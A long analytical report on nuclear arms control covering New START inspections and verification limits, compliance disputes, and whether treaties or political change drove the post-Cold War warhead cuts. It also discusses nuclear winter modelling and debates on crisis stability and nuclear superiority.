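New START kept the database and extended serial numbers to all the missiles and bombers it covered. It ended the permanent watch at Votkinsk and required only that Russia give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the plant. Critics saw this as a serious loss. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that only two of START I's main verification provisions had survived more or less intact. The American government could reply that it had been counting Russian missiles for 15 years, and that Russia was now adding fewer than ten a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. That argument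 was reasonable in 2010, but it depended on production staying low.

### An inspection from notice to report

The first American and Soviet inspections of missile bases took place under the INF Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START* (2010). START I had 12 kinds of inspection. New START reduced them to two and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with operational missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight could be Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites and test ranges. Each Type One inspection combined two kinds of START I inspection, so the 18 were roughly equivalent to 28 under the older treaty. The United States and Russia both used their full quota in 2011 (*New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012). By February 2018 they had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700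 notifications (Arms Control Association, 2018).

On 23 August 2011, ten Russian inspectors carried out a Type One inspection at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. The base had 24 hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Under the treaty's rules, the team would already have known from the shared database which missiles and launchers to expect. American teams prepared in the same way for their visits to Russia. Slides published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show that under START I they assembled in Germany or Japan and entered Russia at agreed points, such as Ulan-Ude in the east.

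At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile to examine. This order meant that the hosts had to commit to a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick.

The hosts then showed the inspectors the missile's front section. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles, the cones that protect the warheads, to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. In some cases, START procedures allowed two inspectors to look into the empty launcher for no more than one minute. The inspectors compared their count with the figure from the briefing and could check serial numbers against the database. The leaders of both teams then signed a report on the inspection. Each government, rather than the inspectors, judged compliance for itself.

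The value of such visits depends on how widely a country cheats. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles at every base. If the United States used all ten Type One inspections on missiles, and each picked one at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year would be:

**1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent**

If only one missile in a hundred had extra warheads, the chance would be about 10 percent. American officials accepted this kind of gap because, since the 1970s, their main test of a treaty had been whether they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A few extra warheads would not have changed the balance between two countries that each had more than a thousand.

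### What inspectors never counted

No treaty let inspectors count stored warheads or tactical weapons, or watch either country dismantle a warhead. In April 2009, before detailed negotiations on New START began, Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed that the treaty would cover only strategic offensive arms, which left out stored and tactical warheads.

These omissions had practical reasons. A silo is easy to see from space and has only one purpose, while a stored warhead is small enough to sit unnoticed in an ordinary building. Tactical weapons often use aircraft and missile launchers that also carry conventional weapons, so counting launchers is a poor way to estimate how many nuclear warheads go with them. To verify dismantlement, an inspector would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it worked, and both governments covered up even the outside of their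 reentry vehicles. Both countries also wanted to keep spare warheads in case relations got worse.

These spares could now greatly enlarge the deployed forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically load another 400 to 500 warheads on submarines, besides the 400 stored for its land-based missiles. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. New START allowed both countries to hold these warheads in reserve.

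### Three disputes and a missile with a red box

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the verification systems of INF, START I and New START had no known major failures, though an undetected violation would not appear in the record. The known violations show how detection worked and what governments did with the evidence.

In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the Soviet border. Its location alone broke the ABM Treaty, so satellite pictures were strong evidence. In 1983 the United States raised the issue in the commission that the SALT agreements had set up for compliance questions. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In 1987 it let three members of the US Congress visit the site. They doubted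 the Soviet explanation, but largely agreed that the radar would be unsuitable for guiding interceptors.

In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. It had been detected quickly, but the dispute took about six years to settle. Podvig and Woolf attribute the outcome mainly to politics: Gorbachev wanted further arms control, and American officials had warned that the Senate might reject START if the radar remained.

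The 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, was much harder to judge. INF inspections had ended in May 2001, so the United States relied on its own intelligence. It concluded that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty would have allowed the long-range test for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. The tests therefore violated the treaty only if both used the same missile, which photographs of a launcher could not prove. Russia denied that the missiles were the same.

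The United States raised its concerns in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017 or describe the alleged violation until November 2018. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. Podvig and Woolf believe that the evidence was convincing, but that the secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve. They also note that the INF inspections were not designed to check the features of new missiles, so continuing them might not have settled the dispute. In February 2019, the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

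In another case, the United States and Russia chose to avoid a dispute. START I banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required a new type to be substantially different from the old one. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which was essentially its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads. Podvig and Woolf argue that this would normally have been a violation, and a militarily important one because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. But the United States decided not to object, and the two sides agreed that Russia would mark the new launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container so that inspectors could tell the RS-24 from the Topol-M.

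In the last years of New START, the United States had to rely on national technical means alone to check Russian compliance. Russia did not allow American inspections from 2022 and stopped providing data and notifications in February 2023, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). American officials could still tell that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But they could say only that its warhead count was probably close to the 1,550 limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

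## Did treaties or political change cause the cuts after the Cold War?

Officials often credit treaties with the fall in warheads since 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, also attributes the shrinking of the Soviet arsenal, from around 40,000 warheads in 1986, to a series of agreements with the United States. The rival view is that the end of the Cold War left both countries with thousands of weapons they no longer wanted, and the treaties recorded the resulting cuts. The treaties and the political change coincided, but cuts made before a treaty took effect, or to weapons no treaty covered, probably had another cause.

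### The American stockpile, year by year

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and dismantles American warheads, has declassified the size of the stockpile at the end of every fiscal year from 1962 to 2023. The stockpile fell from its 1967 peak of 31,255 warheads to 25,830 in 1971, before the United States had signed any treaty limiting the size of its nuclear forces. It then rose to 28,537 in 1974, although SALT I took effect in 1972. By 1986 it had fallen to 23,317, a quarter below the peak. In these years the armed forces were replacing large, old weapons with smaller and more accurate ones. The average yield fell from a peak of more than a megaton to just above 200 kilotons, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997).

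Between 1986 and 2023 the stockpile fell by another 19,569 warheads, and two-thirds of that fall came in two short periods. The stockpile shrank by 8,029 between September 1991 and September 1994, and by 4,914 between 2003 and 2009.

Neither period matches START I, which took effect in December 1994 and gave both countries seven years to meet its limits. From 1994 to 2001 the American stockpile fell by only 453 warheads, or 4 percent. The United States could comply by moving warheads from missiles into storage. In the late 1990s Congress also barred the president from cutting strategic missiles and bombers below START I levels until START II took effect. It never did, so waiting for it may have delayed some cuts.

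### Two speeches in the autumn of 1991

The first of the two steep falls began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. He also promised to take all tactical nuclear weapons off ships and attack submarines, and to cut the stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Gorbachev announced largely matching cuts eight days later. Boris Yeltsin repeated them for the new Russian state in January 1992, with a somewhat deeper cut in air-launched weapons. These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. They included no inspections or exchange of data, and they gave only the share of weapons each country would give up, not the number.

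Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* lists several motives for the initiatives, including savings, the changed situation in Europe and anti-nuclear feeling in Germany and South Korea. But the urgency came from fear that Moscow would lose control of its weapons, and treaty negotiations would have taken too long. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. The Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, had already tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons.

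The American armed forces were also willing to lose these weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed eliminating all tactical weapons at sea, which went further than Bush did. Civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010. Few people took part in Bush's decision. Susan Koch, whose history of the initiatives Sokov and Potter use, says the State Department had no role until the last moment. Fuhrmann and Early, in *Following START*, conclude that the initiatives are hard to explain without considering Bush himself. They think his behaviour best fits prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

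The American stockpile fell by 5,300 warheads in the year after the speech, the largest one-year drop in the declassified record. The United States did not finish carrying out the pledges until 2003, five years later than planned, partly because it had limited capacity to take warheads apart.

Russian compliance is much harder to judge. In 2004 Russia said it had cut the Soviet tactical arsenal by 75 percent, but it did not say how many weapons it had started with. An unofficial estimate puts the number in 1991 at almost 22,000. The two governments also disagreed about what "central storage" meant. The United States took it to mean depots far from the bases that housed delivery vehicles. Russia took it to mean any depot under the defence ministry's nuclear directorate, some of which were at naval bases.

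Later in 2004 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the pledges, but Sokov and Potter think it continued eliminating warheads and finished two or three years later. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry described the initiatives as still fully relevant.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* suggests that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, while Sokov and Potter say at least 25,000. The higher estimate looks high, because three-quarters of 22,000 Soviet weapons plus the whole fall in the American stockpile from 1991 to 1994 comes to about 24,500, and not all of those American warheads were tactical. In the same speech Bush took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert at once, although START I would have allowed seven years to remove them.

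### Cuts that no treaty required

France and Britain offer a rough comparison, because no treaty has ever limited the size of their arsenals. By Kristensen and Norris's estimates, France went from about 540 warheads in 1992 to about 300 in 2013, and Britain from about 500 in the 1970s to 225. Apparently, the end of the Cold War could lead a country to cut nearly half of its arsenal without any treaty requiring it. The American stockpile fell by 65 percent between 1992 and 2013. Treaties may explain some of the difference, but the United States also had far more surplus weapons to give up. The comparison is only rough because French and British leaders made their cuts while treaties were reducing the Soviet and Russian forces they faced.

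In Russia, age and cost also mattered. Soviet-era missiles and submarines were wearing out, and Russia replaced them with fewer new ones. A richer government might have replaced more of them.

George W. Bush's cuts are the best evidence that a president could shrink the arsenal without a treaty. In November 2001 he told Vladimir Putin that the United States was ready to cut its arsenal by two-thirds, and proposed that both countries do so without a formal agreement, as his father had done. Putin agreed to match the reduction but wanted a binding treaty. The compromise was SORT, which Sokov and Potter describe as closer to a joint statement. It covered only deployed strategic warheads, so it cannot explain why the whole American stockpile fell from 10,027 in 2003 to 5,113 in 2009. Most of that fall followed the administration's decision in 2004 to cut the stockpile almost in half. It ordered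 a further cut in 2007.

Mutual cuts need a willing partner even when they are informal. In 2013 President Obama proposed that the United States and Russia each go down to 1,000 deployed strategic warheads by joint declaration, which would have avoided a vote in the Senate. Russia refused to discuss lower limits unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

### Paying to destroy Soviet weapons

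Destroying a missile submarine or a silo is expensive, and Russia had little money in the 1990s. In late 1991 Congress created the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. The table gives the main results from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's final *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

| Weapons | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
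|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |

Technicians deactivate a warhead by removing it from its missile or bomber, without having to dismantle it. The programme also paid for 616 train shipments of warheads and better security at 24 storage sites.

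The scorecard counts everything the programme helped to eliminate, including weapons Russia would have scrapped anyway. START I already obliged Russia to reduce its launchers, and many of the submarines were at the end of their lives. The programme's funding probably made the cuts faster and safer rather than larger. But speed mattered, because someone could steal weapons awaiting destruction in a poor and disorganised country. Lack of money was also a constraint, and Russia gave it as one reason for its slow progress on the 1991 pledges.

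A second American programme turned warhead material into electricity. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons over 20 years. Russian plants diluted it with barely enriched uranium until the share of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, fell from about 90 percent to under 5 percent, which made it useless for a bomb but suitable for power stations. Each tonne of weapons uranium yielded about 29 tonnes of reactor fuel, and for much of the period it supplied about a tenth of American electricity. The last shipment arrived in December 2013.

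If Russia had kept the 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium it diluted for the purchase, the world would now have about 40 percent more highly enriched uranium than it does. Dilution also made the cuts harder to reverse, because Russia would have to enrich the uranium again to use it in weapons. The purchase is often said to have eliminated 20,000 warheads, but that figure is an estimate based on a standard allowance of 25 kilograms per bomb, not a count of actual warheads.

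### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine, about 1,400 in Kazakhstan and about 80 in Belarus. The military had moved the tactical weapons in all three countries to Russia by May 1992. The three governments agreed to send the strategic warheads there too, with Ukraine the last to agree, in 1994, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. USAFacts' *How many nuclear weapons does the US have* reports that the weapons were gone from Kazakhstan by 1995 and from Belarus and Ukraine by 1996. Moving the warheads did not itself reduce the world total, but it prevented the Soviet collapse from creating three more nuclear-armed states.

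Ukraine had promised in 1990 to become a non-nuclear state, but after independence many of its politicians objected to handing the weapons to Russia for nothing. Mariana Budjeryn's history *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes a government that claimed to own the warheads but could not launch them, because Moscow kept control of the launch system. Ukraine might eventually have gained control, but it would then have had to build an expensive nuclear weapons complex while cut off from the Western countries whose recognition and money it needed. Its leaders instead bargained for compensation and security commitments.

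In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the warheads, and the United States promised more aid. In Budapest that December, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum pledging to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day.

START I also took effect that day. A 1992 protocol had made Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties to START I and committed them to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia would not bring START I into force until Ukraine had done so. In this case the treaties did more than record a political decision, because they set out what the new states had to do to be accepted as non-nuclear countries and gave Russia and the United States a joint reason to press them to do it.

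Russia broke the memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again with its full-scale invasion in 2022. The text rules out any use of force against Ukraine's territorial integrity, though Russian officials have argued that it bars only the use of nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The dispute over what the United States and Britain owed is less one-sided. The Ukrainian text uses the word for "guarantees", but the English text uses "assurances", which American negotiators preferred because they did not want to promise military help. Neither version contains a promise to defend Ukraine. Both require the signatories to consult if questions arise about the commitments, and to seek action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faces an attack or threat with nuclear weapons. Many Ukrainians now think these commitments were too little in return for giving up the weapons.

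Belarus may soon host nuclear weapons again. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a storage site there for the weapons appears to be nearly complete.

### Dividing up the decline

The next table breaks down the fall in the two stockpiles since 1986 by cause. The American figures come from the NNSA record, while the Russian ones combine several estimates and are much rougher.

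| Cut | Fall in warheads | Treaty, unilateral decision or both? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1986–1990 | 1,925 | Both: INF and retirement of old weapons | Low |
| US, 1990–1991 | 2,384 | Mostly unilateral, as the Cold War ended | Low |
| US, 1991–1994 | 8,029 | Mostly unilateral: the 1991 initiatives; START I signed but not in force | Fairly high |
| US, 1994–2003 | 952 | Both: START I and routine retirement | Medium |
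| US, 2003–2009 | 4,914 | Unilateral; SORT did not cover stored warheads | High |
| US, 2009–2023 | 1,365 | Both: New START and retirement of stored warheads | Medium |
| Soviet/Russian tactical, since 1991 | about 20,200 | Unilateral: the 1991 initiatives, Soviet collapse and age | Medium on cause, low on number |
| Soviet/Russian strategic, since about 1990 | at least 7,400 | Both: START I, New START, age and cost | Medium |
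| Other Soviet/Russian cuts since 1986 | about 8,000 | Unclear: INF, early retirements and errors in the estimates | Very low |

On these figures, the two stockpiles together fell by about 55,000 warheads. Three large unilateral cuts, the American cuts of 1991–1994 and 2003–2009 and the Soviet and Russian cut in tactical weapons, made up about 60 percent of the fall. Another 18 percent came from cuts in which treaties played a substantial part, and the remaining 22 percent is hard to assign.

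The result depends heavily on the estimate of 22,000 Soviet tactical weapons in 1991. If the true number was 15,000, the share attributed to the three large unilateral cuts drops from 60 to 47 percent, and the unexplained share grows. Estimates of the Russian stockpile in later years are also too uncertain to date the cuts. SIPRI's yearbook for 2011 put it at about 8,000 warheads, while Kristensen and Norris put it at about 4,480 two years later. Russia is unlikely to have retired that many warheads in two years, and much of the difference probably reflects changes in analysts' methods.

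### Did the treaties only record what politics had decided?

The cuts in the number of stockpiled warheads were largely due to political change rather than treaties. The biggest cuts came before START I took effect or in weapons it did not cover, and SORT recorded a reduction that George W. Bush had already offered to make unilaterally.

The argument that the cuts would have happened anyway is much weaker for the INF Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Many of the Soviet missiles were modern SS-20s that Moscow had spent the previous decade deploying, so age cannot explain why it scrapped them. Gorbachev's change of policy was necessary, but he would have found it much harder to give up new missiles if the Americans had kept theirs.

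Defenders of treaties can also reply that a treaty makes cuts harder to reverse, and some of the evidence supports them. Britain planned, without a treaty, to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. In 1997 Russia and NATO began exchanging figures on the share of tactical weapons they had cut. That exchange stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999, while START I inspections continued until the treaty expired in 2009.

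But Russia kept eliminating tactical weapons after it disowned the 1991 pledges. How hard a cut is to reverse often depends more on the hardware than on the legal form. With New START gone, Russia could rearm its bombers within hours or days, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that fully loading its submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on all its land-based missiles could take several years. Replacing a submarine scrapped under START I and Nunn-Lugar would take even longer.

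Treaties made the clearest difference to what each government knew about the other's forces. In New START's last data exchange, Russia declared 1,549 deployed strategic warheads as of 1 September 2022. Gorbachev had offered in 1991 to put tactical weapons under a verifiable treaty too, but no such treaty followed, and for years the American government could say only that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 of them.

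## Did smaller arsenals make nuclear war less likely, or only less deadly?

The American and Soviet (later Russian) stockpiles have shrunk by about 55,000 warheads since 1986. Whether this lowered the expected harm from nuclear war depends on how it affected both the probability and the severity of such a war. Severity is easier to study because scientists can model the effects of a war that has never happened, although they disagree a great deal about the results.

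### Why deaths fall more slowly than warheads

An attacker who aims at people will strike the largest cities first. Later warheads go to smaller towns or to cities already destroyed, so giving up those warheads saves fewer lives than giving up the first ones would.

Suppose a war uses a tenth of the world's warheads, which means 7,030 at the 1986 peak and 1,219 in January 2026. If the attackers spread them evenly, each warhead hits a separate target and kills 50,000 people. If they concentrate on the largest cities, the first 500 warheads kill 300,000 people each, the next 500 kill 100,000 each, and the rest kill 5,000 each. The numbers of deaths per warhead are invented for the example.

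| Targeting | Deaths in 1986 | Deaths in 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 352 million | 61 million | 83% |
| Largest cities first | 230 million | 201 million | 13% |

Cold War planners aimed many warheads at missile silos and airfields, so a government that gives up those warheads first may still threaten as many cities as before.

In more realistic scenarios, too, additional warheads kill fewer people each. In 2022 climate, crop and fishery modellers used an estimate that 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each, exploding over Indian and Pakistani cities, would kill 127 million people directly. With 500 warheads, the toll would be 164 million, so the second 250 would kill less than a third as many people as the first. In a war between the major powers, 4,400 warheads of the same yield would kill 360 million, or about 82,000 each, compared with more than 500,000 each for the first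 250 in South Asia. The comparison between the two wars is rough because the cities are different.

### How burning cities could cool the planet

A nuclear war could also kill people far from any explosion by cooling the climate. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, and its rising hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. But if the soot gets high enough, sunlight heats it and the air around it, and it keeps rising into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to remove it. It can stay there for years, absorbing sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops fail. Scientists call the extreme case nuclear winter.

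Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each use 50 weapons of 15 kilotons. They assumed that the fires would produce about 5 million tonnes of soot. In their model, the soot in the stratosphere took 8.7 years to fall to about 37 percent of its initial amount, and it destroyed 20 to 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, found that 150 million tonnes of soot would lower the global average surface temperature by more than 8°C.

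The 2022 team estimated how such changes would affect the food supply. The first five scenarios in the table are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the major powers. In every scenario, all the weapons hit urban targets.

| Weapons | Yield of each | Soot (teragrams) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
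| 250 | 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Calories from major crops fall 7 percent over the first five years in the smallest scenario, and about 90 percent by the third or fourth year in the largest. The famine estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. If people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 teragrams of soot. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario therefore depends partly on assumptions about how governments would behave.

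### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The famine estimates also depend on soot reaching the stratosphere, and modellers disagree sharply about whether enough would. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied the same war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. They simulated the fires instead of assuming an amount of soot at high altitude. The fires produced 3.7 teragrams of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 km, so weather systems soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

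The dispute is mainly about the fires rather than the climate models. When Reisner and colleagues placed 5 teragrams of soot directly in the upper troposphere, the layer just below the stratosphere, the effects on temperature and rainfall were similar to those in earlier work. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups, also attributes their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

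Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues, whose work underlies most of the nuclear winter estimates, objected that the fire the Los Alamos team modelled had too little fuel, more like a suburb than a city centre, and too much wind. The simulation also left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into clouds, which helps smoke rise, and it covered only 40 minutes.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered that the winds in its simulation were too weak to prevent a firestorm, and that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere does so early. The team also ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel. It agreed that the heat from clouds needed more research and that its original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most of their buildings are concrete.

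A later study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), suggests that the climate effect depends largely on how much fuel there is to burn. It found no effect on the global climate if the fires burned 10 kg of fuel per square metre. With 160 kg per square metre, and 100 simultaneous fires resembling the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface, but the effect lasted only about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

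Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), concludes that nobody can yet put precise figures on the environmental and social effects of a given nuclear war, and it does not declare either group right. Scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how modern cities burn, how much soot the fires emit, and how people would respond. The uncertainty grows with every step from the explosion to the famine. The committee, which did no modelling of its own, recommended that several research teams model the same scenarios and compare the results.

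The committee also found that plausible wars today would involve far fewer and smaller explosions than those in 1980s studies, some of which assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and the others have 400, 150 and one. The committee assumes that countries would use only about half their stockpiles and keep the rest in reserve.

This is good evidence that the cuts made the worst possible war less severe. The 2022 study's largest scenario uses 4,400 warheads, slightly more than the 4,012 now deployed worldwide. But governments still have 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles, and 500 of them, about 5 percent, would be enough for the scenario in which 2.5 billion people die of famine. If that estimate is anywhere near right, the cuts have not removed the danger of a global famine.

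Reducing the soot from a nuclear war may also reduce the cooling more than proportionally. In the preprint *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025), Cheung, Kushner and colleagues used a Canadian climate model to compare the effects of 12 and 24 teragrams of soot. Six to fifteen years after the war, average cooling was 0.17°C with the smaller amount and 0.62°C with the larger one, so halving the soot removed more than 70 percent of the long-term cooling. A thicker soot cloud absorbs more heat, which lifts more of the soot into the stratosphere. If this result holds in other models, an arsenal cut that left fewer cities burning could prevent a disproportionate share of the famine deaths.

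### Two ways to cut to the same number

The probability of war depends partly on crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Schelling thought that arms control had lost sight of this aim by the mid-1980s. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), Schelling criticised "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers". He argued that nobody had given a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers, except to save money. He wanted both sides to have weapons that could survive a first strike but could not carry one out.

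An example shows why the type of weapon matters. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and a warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it hits. An attacker who aims two warheads at every silo would destroy 96 percent of them. The two countries then agree to cut their warheads by 90 percent. Each country can either scrap 90 missiles or keep all 100 with one warhead apiece.

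| Force on each side | Warheads | Missiles the attacker fires | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with ten warheads | 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 missiles with ten warheads | 100 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 100 missiles with one warhead | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

Two agreements that each leave 100 warheads per side can have opposite effects on the incentive to strike first. If each side has ten large missiles with ten warheads each, whoever strikes first has a good chance of disarming the other while keeping most of its own force. If each side has 100 single-warhead missiles, the attacker has only one warhead for each silo, so attacking them all would use up its entire force and still leave the defender with 20 missiles.

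SALT I counted only launchers, so it did nothing to prevent the unstable practice of putting several warheads on each land-based missile. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay from the Reagan years, warned that with multiple warheads an attacker could hope to overwhelm fixed missile sites even if both sides had equal forces. START II would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect. American silo missiles now carry one warhead each, while Russia still deploys land-based missiles with several.

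The example exaggerates the danger because both countries also have submarines. A submarine that the attacker cannot find can retaliate even if every silo is destroyed, so neither government could count on disarming the other.

### Fewer accidents and more time to decide

Cuts can also lower the probability of war by leaving fewer weapons to mishandle or steal. If each weapon carries the same risk of an accident, cutting the arsenal by 83 percent should reduce accidents by the same proportion. Schelling rejected the idea that smaller numbers make accidental launch or misuse less likely, but he did not explain why in the 1985 essay.

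He had given a reason in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces. A government with few weapons may fear losing them all in a surprise attack and react hastily to a false alarm. A government with a large, secure force can afford to wait and check. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different dangers. The 1991 initiatives removed thousands of tactical weapons from ships and army units, which surely made theft and unauthorised use less likely. Both superpowers still had enough weapons that could survive an attack.

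The INF Treaty gave leaders more time to decide by removing American Pershing II missiles from West Germany. Those missiles could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, compared with about half an hour for a missile fired from the United States. Submarines close to the coast could still strike quickly after the Pershings had gone. In Barrett and colleagues' fault tree, keeping submarines away from the other country's coast sharply lowers the risk of inadvertent war. This suggests that the extra minutes matter, but the fault tree does not measure the treaty's effect.

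### Counterforce and the fear of being disarmed

A first strike becomes more likely to succeed if one side's arsenal shrinks while the other side improves its counterforce weapons, which target nuclear forces rather than cities. In 2006, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found that it would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons, partly because the Russian force had become smaller and less ready since the Cold War. They later argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making weapons harder to hide or protect in silos, and that further cuts could therefore be dangerous.

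Governments act as if this matters. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several researchers, including Lieber and Press, who find that nuclear-armed states have kept trying to make their rivals' forces vulnerable, even though standard deterrence theory implies that doing so is pointless once both sides can retaliate.

A president may still consider a strike reckless even if it succeeds in a model, because it would have to come as a surprise and destroy nearly everything, since a handful of surviving warheads could kill millions of people. The greater danger is probably that a government afraid of such an attack would put its forces on high alert or plan to launch them on warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Lieber and Press show that this fear could be reasonable, but not that cuts have made war more likely. The years without nuclear war since 2006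 are far too few to settle the question.

### Does a larger arsenal help in a crisis?

Another worry is that a country with fewer weapons will deter its enemies less well. Two studies published in January 2013 seem to contradict each other on the value of nuclear weapons in a crisis, and the world politics blog Duck of Minerva invited their authors to debate.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, analysed 52 cases from 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, each pairing a nuclear-armed state with a nuclear-armed opponent. He found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, uses the same cases and finds that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior states to achieve their basic goals. Kroenig argues that a state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear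 war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one than its opponent is.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and that using them would harm the attacker so much that the threat is hard to believe.

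The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they make different comparisons and define success differently. Kroenig looks only at crises between nuclear-armed states and compares their arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states with nuclear weapons to states without them. Kroenig also counts a state as winning if it defends what it already has, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only cases in which the target gives in. Nuclear weapons could therefore help a state resist demands without helping it get others to accept its own.

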